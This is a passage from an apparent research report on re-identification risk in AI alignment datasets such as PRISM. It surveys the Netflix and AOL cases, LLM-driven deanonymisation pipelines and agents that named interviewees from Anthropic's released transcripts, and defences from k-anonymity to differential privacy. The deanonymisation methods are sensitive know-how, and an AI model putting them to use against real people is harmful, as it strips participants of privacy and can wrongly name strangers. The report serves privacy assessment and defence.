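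Netflix cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010 and announced that it had settled the lawsuit (Lohr, 2010, *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit*). The FTC closed its investigation the same day. In its closing letter (Mithal, 2010), the FTC recorded Netflix's promise to share any future dataset only with researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The FTC also stated that closing the investigation was not a finding on whether Netflix had broken the law. Neither the lawsuit nor the investigation produced a ruling on whether the ratings counted as identifying information.

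In their open letter, Narayanan and Shmatikov regretted the cancellation. They had expected Netflix to ask subscribers for permission or to let researchers analyse the data through an online system without downloading it. They also recommended differential privacy, which researchers had already begun to adapt to recommendation systems.

### From films to model responses

Alignment datasets are at least as sparse as the Netflix file. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any response was scored by more than one person. The median Community Alignment participant made 67 comparisons, which is fewer than the average number of ratings per Netflix subscriber but far more than the eight ratings in the simulations.

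With alignment data, however, the attacker usually lacks a second set of ratings to match against. Netflix and IMDb ratings can be linked because a film has the same title on both sites. A model's response may exist only once, because the same prompt can produce different wording the next day, and people rarely publish scores for chatbot responses under their own names. The IMDb attack therefore has no direct equivalent. Some indirect routes remain, but Narayanan and Shmatikov's experiments do not demonstrate any of them on alignment data.

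The same person might take part in two studies whose research teams both release their data. PRISM and OvertonBench both recruited through Prolific, whose workers can join many studies. If two teams derived participant codes from the Prolific worker ID by the same public formula, each person would have the same code in both files, and an attacker could match the records without scoring them. Including a secret value specific to each study in the formula prevents this. Without matching codes, the attacker would have to compare answers. If a later study repeated PRISM's slider questions about AI traits, the attacker could start with those, because participants' sets of answers are nearly unique. A scoring rule like the Netflix one would tolerate small changes between sittings.

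Finding the people who appear in both files is hard. PRISM has 338 American-born participants, and Prolific's pool has 36,205 eligible American workers. If a second study recruited 1,000 people at random from that pool, about nine would also be in PRISM. The true overlap would be larger if a few very active workers join most studies, and smaller if the pool changed between the two studies. The attacker would have to find those nine correct pairs among 338,000 possible pairs. Even a method that wrongly linked only one pair in a thousand would produce about 338 false matches, so fewer than 3 in 100 of its links would be right.

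Even without a name, a correct link could combine political views from one study with religion and marital status from the other, leaving fewer people who fit the whole profile. An attacker who learned the name behind one record would also know the name behind the other.

### Prompts repeated in public

A participant might also post a prompt online, perhaps by sharing a screenshot of a strange reply or asking the same question on a forum. If the wording is unusual, an attacker can search the released conversations for it. A prompt that only one participant wrote is like a film that only one subscriber rated, which would have an infinite weight (1 / log 1) in the Netflix formula. An attacker who knows such a prompt needs no other item to find the participant's record.

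An attacker could also use a less exact clue if it could be dated. PRISM records when each conversation ended, so if a participant posted that evening about arguing with a chatbot over abortion, the attacker could narrow the search to conversations on that topic within a few hours. Dates were the main evidence for one of the two IMDb matches, and few studies of people's preferences need times recorded to the second. It is unknown how many participants post about their conversations, and this method would not work on those who never do.

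### Habits of rating and explaining

The remaining route needs no shared items. If people judge and explain in stable ways, those habits could identify them even when the prompts differ. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the most relevant evidence in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, although they were trying to teach language models to imitate particular annotators, not to re-identify anyone. They studied two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each label in writing. In the main dataset, the annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

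The four participants had visible habits. One wrote the longest explanations. Another used words such as "might" and "could", the first person and the neutral label more often than the others did. To check whether such differences could be due to chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the names among the four explanations of each item 5,000 times. The real differences were much larger than those the shuffling produced.

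They then trained a program to tell which of the four had written an explanation, and tested it on items it had not seen. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The program reached only 41.9 per cent when it used a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, because these numbers mostly reflected the item under discussion. Removing the part that the item accounted for raised accuracy to 56.5 per cent. Averaging many explanations by the same person improved accuracy much more, because it cancels out the topics and leaves the person's writing habits. In that test, accuracy rose from 57.3 per cent with one explanation to 96.4 per cent with fifty.

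If everyone in Community Alignment explained the average 44 per cent of their comparisons, the median participant wrote about 29 reasons, and the most active wrote far more. That may be enough for habits to show. But picking out one person among 3,603 is much harder than among four, because it takes about 11.8 bits of information rather than 2. Chen and colleagues' results don't show how quickly accuracy would fall with so many candidates. They also trained and tested within one task, whereas an attacker would probably have to recognise someone across different tasks.

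The accuracies are also weak evidence of how well scores alone identify people, because the program always had the explanations too. A habit of giving extreme scores on PRISM's slider may well be stable, but thousands of people could share it. Written explanations contain far more detail. They are also much more likely to have a counterpart elsewhere under a real name, because people publish reviews, comments and posts far more often than ratings of chatbots. More recent attacks use language models to compare such texts.

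## Re-identifying people from what they write

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches, made by more than 650,000 users over three months, for researchers to study. AOL replaced each user's name with a number but kept that user's searches together under it. Reporters at the *New York Times* read the searches of user 4417749, and Schneier (2006) quotes their account in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*. The user had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, and several people with the surname Arnold. Using phone listings, the reporters found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL removed the file within days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

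Her searches worked as quasi-identifiers, and matching the combination against phone listings revealed her name. AOL's user number then linked her name to everything else she had searched for, including her friends' illnesses. PRISM's participant code would link an identified participant to their conversations in the same way.

The attack also needed a person to read the searches and notice which ones mattered. Repeating that for 650,000 users would have taken an impractical amount of work, which protected most people whose writing appeared under a number or a pseudonym. Language models have weakened this protection by removing much of the work.

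### Turning sentences into attributes

A language model can read a long record in seconds and list what it reveals about the writer, including facts the writer never stated. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) describes 500 samples of Reddit posts that Staab and colleagues assembled to test this ability, and gives the example of someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after coming home from school. The series ran from 1990 to 1991, which would make the writer about 45 to 50 by 2024. An attacker can use that age range like any other quasi-identifier.

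Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested such inferences on chatbot conversations. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age, gender and country. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which a filter had detected an explicit self-description, then had an openly available model guess the three attributes from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. (Country may have been partly a matter of language, since a history in Portuguese points to Brazil.)

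The errors followed stereotypes. The model mistook half of the women for men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An attacker who trusted these guesses would look for the wrong kind of person, which might protect the participant but could lead the attacker to someone else.

A single PRISM conversation reveals much less than a donated ChatGPT history. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to predict seven attributes of a participant from one conversation. They compared it with a rule that always picks the most common answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored higher than the rule only for gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It scored slightly lower than the rule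 for religion and far lower for education. The difference from the ChatGPT histories is not surprising, because those contained roughly a thousand messages each and a PRISM conversation has three or four prompts. Combining a participant's six or so conversations would give a model more text, but Neplenbroek and colleagues did not do this.

This result is less reassuring for PRISM than it looks, because the survey file already gives all seven attributes. An attacker would search the conversations for details the survey leaves out, such as a town, an employer, a job title or an illness.

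### The four stages of an attack

Attributes become dangerous when an attacker can match them to a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) divides this matching into four stages, modelled on the Netflix attack.

In the first step of the attack, extraction, a model condenses everything a person has written into a short profile of their work, places, education and interests. Narayanan and Shmatikov could skip this step because film ratings already come as a table. In the next step, search, a program converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that profiles with similar content have similar numbers. Comparing embeddings takes so little compute that the program can rank tens of thousands of candidates.

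A more capable model then checks the most promising candidates for details that agree or conflict. For example, two engineers in the same city may have nearly identical embeddings even though one graduated ten years after the other. In the last stage, calibration, the attacker estimates how likely each proposed match is to be right and keeps only those above a threshold, much as the Netflix algorithm kept only matches with a high enough eccentricity. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

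Lermen and colleagues measured what the stages contribute by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because those 987 users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
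|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching on 332 attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extraction, search and reasoning, with calibrated confidence | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Search alone finds people who resemble the target but often fails to identify which of them is the target. The reasoning stage is therefore most useful to an attacker who can tolerate very few mistakes. It also reduces the loss of recall in larger pools. As the pool grew from 1,000 candidates to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68 to 55 per cent with reasoning, and from 48 to 27 per cent without it.

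Every target in this test had a match among the candidates, which a real attacker can seldom assume. Lermen and colleagues show how precision changes when some targets have none. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Let t be the share of those targets whom the attacker names correctly, and m the share whom the attacker names wrongly. Let u be the share of the unmatched targets for whom the attacker names anyone at all. Then

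precision = πt / (πt + πm + (1 − π)u)

A hypothetical attack correctly names 45 per cent of the targets who have a match (t = 0.45), wrongly names 3 per cent of them (m = 0.03), and names 5 per cent of the targets who have no match (u = 0.05). If every target has a match, 94 per cent of the names are right. If only one target in ten has a match, the same attack's precision falls to 48 per cent. The attacker can restore precision by raising the threshold, but will then name fewer people. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could find about 9 per cent of the people with a match at 90 per cent precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had one.

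### Two attacks on Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. An AI system conducted the interviews and asked each of the 125 scientists who took part to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. The answers are especially useful to an attacker because scientists publish their projects under their own names.

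Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to look for the projects. In 24 of the 125 interviews, the scientist mentioned at least one published work. The system reported very high confidence in a match for seven of these 24 interviews. Li compared the transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

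Six of the 125 scientists in the release, or about 5 per cent, is a better estimate of the share this attack exposed than six of 24, or 25 per cent. Finding a publication identifies the interviewee if it is a thesis with one author, but a paper by five people leaves five candidates. No participant confirmed a match, so the six rest on Li's judgement, although the methods, timelines and make-up of the research teams agreed closely enough to make coincidence unlikely. The number may grow as more of the projects described in the transcripts are published. In the rejected case, the project seemed to be under review at a journal, and an attacker could find the paper once it was published.

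The interviews contain material that participants might not want colleagues to read. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised the people they worked with, and some described uses of AI that an institution or journal might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people in the same interviews using an agent, a language model that chooses what to search for and when to stop. They selected 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The agent named 11 of them, and after checking by hand the team judged nine of the names to be right, though only the participants could confirm them. In the other two cases, details in the transcript contradicted the named scientist's academic record. The success rate of 27 per cent was close to Li's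 25 per cent, but both groups came from the same 125 interviews, so the number of scientists correctly named rose by half, from six to nine.

### Targets whose names are known

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 Hacker News users whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, account names and personal links, but kept employers, universities and places. The agent then searched the web for each person, naming 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and giving no name for almost all the rest. This is 67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

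These users were easy targets because people who link an account to their real name have little reason to avoid mentioning an employer on it, and the edited summaries kept such details. The same agent did less well with 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their CVs. It identified nine, with one wrong name. Their posts were less distinctive, and many were about general questions in software engineering.

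Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess more often about an ordinary profile than about an easy one. This is plausible when the threshold stays fixed, but precision would still fall if fewer ordinary people could be identified, because the same number of wrong guesses would make up a larger share of the total.

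Two larger experiments on Reddit show how strongly recall depends on the amount of text. Both tried to link two parts of a person's activity rather than find a name. The first covered 9,781 people who had discussed films in both a general forum and specialist ones. At 90 per cent precision, the attack linked 3 per cent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The second used comment histories split in two, with a year's gap between the halves. The attack matched about a third of these users at 99 per cent precision, but each half contained at least 100 comments.

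### Synthetic interviews about real people

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tests re-identification on simulated interviews with people whose identities are known. Anthropic's interviews lack confirmed identities, and the Hacker News accounts are not interviews. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work, and who had each linked to at least one public web page. One language model extracted facts about each person from these pages, and another wrote an interview in which that person discusses AI at work, using eight questions modelled on Anthropic's. Wen and Li instructed the second model to hint at direct identifiers without stating them, then checked the transcripts and removed all personal names.

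These transcripts look realistic. When 30 people judged a mixture of them and Anthropic's real transcripts, they correctly told which were real 49.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the five strongest each identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the 822 people. These figures overstate what an attacker could act on, because an attempt counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere among the names the model proposed. However, the models' confidence ratings helped to separate right names from wrong ones. For six of the combinations with web search, between 18 and 45 per cent of all proposed names were right, but the share was between 89 and 97 per cent among the names the model rated as highly likely.

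The models had the most difficulty finding a relevant page. Once a person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified that person 91 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53 per cent of the transcripts. Three models could also name between 15 and 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking an attacker's web access would therefore not protect someone who is well documented online.

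Success varied by profession. Counting only confident answers, the models identified on average 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications usually point to one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. The interviews were also about work, so professors had more occasion to mention distinctive details.

The 47–48 per cent figure measures how often current models can find people who have a public page, as everyone in the sample did. It is a poor guide to the risk for the average study participant, because 57 per cent of the sample were journalists, filmmakers, company founders and chief executives, professors or actors. The test is also somewhat circular, because the details in each transcript came from pages that a search engine might return. Wen and Li warn against reading the result as an estimate for the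 population.

Their other experiment, which ran the attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, gives a better idea of the rate among ordinary professionals. At first the attack produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but nearly half of these answers named Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. Wen and Li then repeated the promising cases up to four times and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 people, or 3.4 per cent, and the rate was higher among scientists than among other workers. Some of the 43 may be wrong, because repetition removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes consistently. The procedure could also have missed people whom a more persistent attacker would find.

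An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. In this release, 3.4 per cent is 43 people, and naming the wrong person also does harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, it usually named a specific stranger.

The rate is also likely to rise as models improve. Wen and Li compared 12 configurations on 143 transcripts, and at least one model had already identified the person in each. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42 per cent of these people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. The two models differ in more than age, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of 15 months' progress. But attackers can use better tools on a transcript long after it is published, and masking the names in it does not stop most of these attacks.

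### What this means for PRISM

PRISM's participants wrote less than the people in these tests. Each wrote about 19 prompts averaging about 13 words, or 250 words in total. Kirk and colleagues also collected a comment averaging 29 words after each conversation, which adds about 170 words per person, and the self-description adds roughly 45. The total is around 460 words, not counting any instructions the participant wrote for an ideal AI. The person in a synthetic AgentDoxx interview speaks about 800 words.

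The subject matter makes a bigger difference. An interviewer who asks about someone's work gets facts that also appear on staff pages and in publications. PRISM participants discussed values and controversial topics, and an opinion on abortion or immigration seldom leads to one person's web page. *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces part of the real record of a retired man aged 55 to 64, who writes in his self-description that people achieve more when they work together. An agent searching the web for that sentiment would be unlikely to find him.

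Other participants will have written something more specific. Suppose a participant tells a model that she teaches at the only secondary school on a small island and asks how to oppose its closure. The school's website lists 15 teachers. Her PRISM profile adds that she is between 55 and 64, divorced and born in another country, so someone who knows the staff could probably narrow the list to one. None of the attacks on interviews had such a profile to work with, so their success rates do not account for this advantage.

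An attacker who knows that someone took part in PRISM has only 1,500 records to compare with what that person has published elsewhere. This resembles the search for LinkedIn users on Hacker News, where recall was 68 per cent in a pool of 1,000. But PRISM's records are much shorter than most active users' comment histories, so that figure is a poor guide to recall on PRISM.

Short conversations can still link a person to an existing account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) considered a company that receives prompts without names and compares them with the earlier conversations of its known customers. They used real conversations from SWE-Chat, where programmers work with coding assistants, and WildChat, where people talk to general chatbots. The median WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user, close to PRISM's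 average of about 44.

Pham and colleagues set the attack so that it wrongly linked no more than 10 per cent of the people who had no earlier history. It then correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 SWE-Chat users, and for up to about 10 per cent of WildChat users. The WildChat result is well above chance but would be of limited use to an attacker, because false links would be about as common as correct ones if as many people lacked a history as had one. SWE-Chat conversations are probably easier to link because programmers return to the same projects.

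A similar attack on PRISM would require a large store of chatbot conversations linked to known accounts, which few organisations besides AI companies have. Many PRISM participants probably have conversations in such stores, since 84 per cent had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. But the study steered them towards topics they might never raise with their own chatbot, which would make the records harder to match.

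According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, participants in Community Alignment began about three quarters of the English conversations with one of 560 ready-made prompts, so an attacker can learn little about them from those opening messages. The participants' own words are mostly in their later messages and in the reasons they gave for their choices.

No published study appears to have tried to name the participants in PRISM, Community Alignment or any similar preference dataset. Neplenbroek and colleagues come closest, but they guessed attributes rather than identities. If the 3.4 per cent rate from Anthropic's interviews applied to PRISM, about 50 participants would be identifiable from the open web. The true number could well be lower because PRISM's texts are shorter and seldom about work, but the attached profiles raise it by an unknown amount. A research team could measure the rate by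 collecting new conversations under PRISM's instructions from people who agree in advance to say whether a proposed name is theirs.

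## k-anonymity and other ways of hiding people in groups

Most of the attacks described so far rely on a combination of details that fits only one person. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed a way to remove such combinations before publishing a table. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows only those details about a target finds at least k matching records and has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one.

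A publisher can make a dataset k-anonymous using two operations. Generalisation replaces a value with a coarser one, such as a country with its continent. Suppression deletes a value, or a whole record, that still stands out.

### Eight participants in groups of two

In this invented example, eight participants scored a model's defence of legal abortion from 1 to 100. Age, country and religion are the quasi-identifiers, and the score is the sensitive value. The arrows show what the publisher changes.

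| Participant | Age | Country | Religion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 → 18–34 | France → Europe | Catholic → Christian | 88 |
| 2 | 29 → 18–34 | Germany → Europe | Protestant → Christian | 41 |
| 3 | 33 → 18–34 | Spain → Europe | Catholic → Christian | 70 |
| 4 | 38 → 35–54 | Kenya → Africa | Protestant → Christian | 3 |
| 5 | 45 → 35–54 | Nigeria → Africa | Catholic → Christian | 3 |
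| 6 | 58 → 55+ | Mexico → Latin America | None | 95 |
| 7 | 67 → 55+ | Chile → Latin America | None | 60 |
| 8 | 71 → deleted | New Zealand → deleted | Sikh → deleted | 52 → deleted |

Putting the ages into bands creates no matches by itself, because no two participants share a country. Replacing countries with continents matches participant 1 with participant 3 and participant 6 with participant 7. Merging Catholics and Protestants then puts participants 2, 4 and 5 in one group. Participant 8 still matches nobody. The publisher could keep this record by hiding the region and religion of everyone over 55, but two other records would lose that information, so the publisher deletes participant 8's record instead. The other seven form groups of three, two and two, so the table is 2-anonymous.

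Suppose a colleague of participant 4 knows her age, country and religion, and knows that she took part. The colleague finds two matching records and cannot tell which is hers, but both have a score of 3, so the colleague learns her score. This is called attribute disclosure, and k-anonymity does not prevent it.

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues consider a table of 60,000 people in groups of five, with a sensitive attribute that has three equally common values and is unrelated to the other columns. They estimate that in about one group in 81, all five people would share the same value, which would expose some 740 people. The number would be higher if people with similar profiles tended to hold similar views, as they often do on abortion. Outside knowledge can also expose someone in a group with mixed values. A friend who has heard participant 7 call himself undecided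 can rule out the score of 95 and infer that his score is 60.

### Requiring variety within each group

To prevent this, Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, this means ℓ different values. A stricter version uses entropy, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread:

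−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ

Here p(s) is the share of the group with value s. An attacker must rule out at least ℓ − 1 values to be certain which one the target has.

The African pair in the table fails this test even for ℓ = 2. Merging it with the three Europeans solves the problem, but the publisher can then describe all five only as Christians aged 18 to 54 from Europe or Africa. If participant 5 had scored 6 instead of 3, the pair would have passed without merging, but the colleague would still have learned that participant 4 strongly disliked the response.

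*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) identified this weakness and a second one. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 people test positive for a virus, and that one group is half positive and half negative. The group is 2-diverse, but anyone known to be in it appears to have a 50 per cent chance of being infected.

Their remedy, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, dividing this distance by 99, the widest possible gap between scores, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair with scores of 3 and 6 is then about 0.48 from the whole table, and the merged group of five is about 0.10 from it. A threshold of 0.3 would reject the pair and accept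 the merged group.

Li and colleagues accept that t-closeness limits what anyone can learn about how the quasi-identifiers relate to the sensitive attribute, because that relationship exposes people. But researchers want to find that same relationship in an alignment dataset. If religious and non-religious participants score a response very differently, a strict threshold hides the difference.

The two repairs, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, also depend on the publisher correctly guessing which columns an attacker might know. If an attacker could know any column, including the score, both reduce to plain k-anonymity, as Cohen (2022) notes in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*.

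### Too many columns

If a publisher cautiously treats every column as a quasi-identifier, there are soon too few people to fill the groups. Suppose the publisher reduces every attribute to two equally common values. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. In a file of 1,500 people whose attributes are unrelated, a participant would match about 1.5 others, on average, on all ten attributes. With 15 attributes, the average falls to about 0.05, and about 96 per cent of participants would match no one else.

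Adding people helps little. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated that even with 300 million people in the file, roughly the population of the United States, the chance that an occupied combination of attributes contains at least two people falls sharply between about 25 and 35 attributes. Real attributes are correlated, which makes grouping easier, so he also tested simulated shopping records with 100 possible items. He added false buyers at random until half the customers appeared to have bought each item. Even so, the share of customers who matched anyone else fell steeply once an attacker could know 15 to 20 items.

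Choosing better groups does not solve this, because a good group contains similar people, and as attributes multiply, a person's nearest neighbour in the data becomes almost as distant as the farthest. Aggarwal measured the information lost by merging records as the distance between them divided by the largest distance in the file. In the shopping data, even the best possible pairing lost 50 to 60 per cent once an attacker could use 50 to 60 items.

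### Two releases about the same person

A k-anonymous table can also expose people when someone compares it with another table. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of a 28-year-old woman who has visited two hospitals in the same city. One hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous one. Her employer knows her age and ZIP code, and knows that she visited both hospitals, so he finds four possible records in the first table and six in the second. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so it must be hers.

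They tested the attack on two sets of census records. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, grouped each sample separately with k = 5, and compared the occupations listed in each shared person's two groups. Only one occupation appeared in both groups for about 12 per cent of the shared people in one dataset and 60 per cent in the other. The second dataset had 247 occupation categories and the first had 14, which probably explains much of the gap, since with more categories two groups were less likely to have another occupation in common by chance.

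Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness reduced the exposure but left much of it, and made the groups much larger. In the second dataset, with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 with ℓ-diversity and 1,300 with t-closeness, which would be most of the people in PRISM.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the target is in both files. If that is plausible, a publisher has to consider everything already released about the same people. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that a statistical agency might have to cancel a planned release because it interacts with earlier ones, even if each looked safe alone. Research teams that recruit from the same Prolific pool have the same problem, but no single agency tracks what they publish. Differential privacy, by contrast, has a rule for adding up the risk from repeated releases.

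### Reversing the blurring

A sensible publisher blurs the data no more than necessary, and Cohen shows that an attacker can exploit this. In the invented table, participants 4 and 5 both appear as Christian. If both had been Catholic, or both Protestant, the publisher would have left the more specific label in place. An attacker who knows that these are the publisher's only categories under "Christian" can conclude that the pair contains one of each. Cohen calls this kind of inference downcoding.

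Cohen proves that for some datasets with many attributes, every method that blurs values along a fixed hierarchy, and no more than necessary, is vulnerable. With high probability, an attacker can narrow the blurred values of at least three eighths of the attributes in a constant share of the records. The attack works even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier, so ℓ-diversity and t-closeness do not prevent it. He constructed the data distributions for the proof and did not attack the output of real grouping software, so it is still unknown how often ordinary tables are vulnerable.

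### The edX release

Cohen's other attack used real data, the records of 476,532 students from 16 courses on edX, which Harvard and MIT released in 2014 from their online teaching platform. The team chose k = 5, following US Department of Education guidance under which three is the minimum group size and five to ten is safer. Angiuli, Blitzstein and Waldo explain in *How to De-Identify Your Data* (2015) that this was a standard for sharing the data legally and didn't guarantee that nobody could re-identify a student.

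The team grouped the data separately on several sets of columns. Each course had its own set, which included gender, year of birth, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. Another set covered the combination of courses a student took. When Cohen combined all the sets, he found that 33,925 students, or 7.1 per cent, were unique. Many students had left their gender or year of birth blank, so a person's real record might be one with a blank instead of the one that matched their details. When he allowed for this, 9,125 students were still unique.

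The team had not counted course certificates as quasi-identifiers, though people list them on LinkedIn. Cohen selected 135 students who were unique in the dataset by their certificates, alone or combined with one demographic detail, and searched LinkedIn for them by hand. He found three, roughly estimating his confidence at 90 to 95 per cent, and learned that each had enrolled in a course without completing it. He could not confirm the matches because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students. Three in 135 is a low rate, especially for such distinctive students, but the search required only a $119.95 LinkedIn subscription. Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

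The grouping also distorted the data. The Harvard and MIT team compared the original 841,687 course registrations with two 5-anonymous versions, one that relied more on deletion and one more on coarser values.

| Measure | Original | More deletion | More coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations removed | None | 24% | 18% |
| Registrations that earned a certificate | 5.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Share of women | 29% | 26% | 26% |
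| Median recorded actions, students who opened at least half the course or earned a certificate | 3,645 | 2,052 | 2,194 |
| Correlation between grade and forum posts | 0.146 | 0.156 | 0.064 |

The certificate rate nearly halved because the most active students often had unusual numbers of forum posts, which made their records rare and therefore likely to be removed. The share of students with a bachelor's degree hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have seen nothing wrong.

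Angiuli and colleagues later reduced this bias by using categories that each held at least 5,000 records. The share of students at each level of participation then stayed within three percentage points of the original. But larger categories distorted the correlations more, and the best compromise depended on what a researcher wanted to measure.

### Grouping a table like PRISM

A publisher who wanted a 5-anonymous version of PRISM could start with the survey columns, grouping countries into regions and merging the six age bands into four. The publisher would also have to remove the participants' own wording on religion and ethnicity and the exact finishing times. Even then, four age bands, two genders, five regions, four religious categories and three marital statuses would make 480 combinations, or about three participants for each. Participants would cluster in the common combinations,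 so a young, single, non-religious Briton might keep every detail while many others could not.

The smallest categories would disappear first. At k = 5, the three Sikh participants could not keep that label, even if the publisher blurred all their other details. The five Hindu participants could keep theirs only if they all had the same age band, gender, region and marital status. The publisher would have to move anyone who could not keep their label into "other" or delete them. As with edX, the missing people would be a biased sample, including many whose preferences an average is most likely to miss. Losing them would defeat much of the purpose of recruiting them.

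Conversations are harder to group than demographic profiles. A paragraph can't be made general enough to match what four other people wrote, so the only way to make the texts match is to delete them. Scores are also hard to group, because few PRISM responses have scores from more than one person. Community Alignment's ready-made prompts create more overlap, but even 20 choices between two responses allow over a million patterns.

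Grouping the profiles but not the text would give little protection. If a profile's country is changed from Kenya to Africa, a message that mentions living in Nairobi still reveals the country. A friend who knew that someone took part might need to read only five self-descriptions to recognise the right one. Removing the participant code would help more, because an attacker could no longer easily collect one person's conversations, but it would also remove the individual histories that personalised alignment needs.

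### The case for grouping

The edX team concluded that anonymised files could not support good open social science, and proposed relying more on researchers' legal and ethical duties. Barth-Jones replied that calling anonymisation obsolete was short-sighted, according to IAPP's *Epidemiologist*, a news summary from an association of privacy professionals. *How Anonymous Is Anonymity?* (Barth-Jones, 2015) adds that counting people by their characteristics makes both re-identification and population research possible. On this view, useful data carries some risk of re-identification, and publishers should keep that risk small.

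Powar and Beresford also argue for managing risk instead of seeking guarantees. Nobody can list every outside source that an attacker might link to a dataset, and methods with strict guarantees often rest on narrow assumptions or make the data hard to use.

Dataset publishers could follow statistical agencies, which commonly publish coarse data for everyone and let only approved researchers work with detailed records. Grouping then has to stop only casual or bulk searches of the public files, while contracts and supervision protect the detailed records. Barth-Jones's hospital example, in which a purchased list identified almost nobody, suggests that coarse columns can stop such searches well. Defenders have also pointed to the lack of successful attacks on data that experts prepared properly, although Cohen's edX matches weaken that argument.

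This is a reasonable case for publishing a PRISM survey file with a few coarse columns. It does not support publishing the conversations with it, because an agency following this model would keep such detailed records out of the public file.

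## How differential privacy works

k-anonymity describes a published table, and it fails when an attacker brings knowledge that the publisher did not expect. Differential privacy, which researchers first defined in 2006, describes the procedure that turns data into a published result. The procedure must include some randomness, and the probability of any result must be nearly the same whether or not a given person's data went into it.

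### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one lacks a single person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality means that including someone's data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without that data. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so including the data can't make a result much less likely either.

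The same factor limits what an observer can learn. Seeing the result can multiply the observer's odds that a person took part by e^ε at most. Someone who knew that an acquaintance belonged to Prolific's small New Zealand pool could put the chance that they took part in PRISM at about one in five. If PRISM's team had published only differentially private results, these would have been the limits:

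| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 20% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 22% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 73% |
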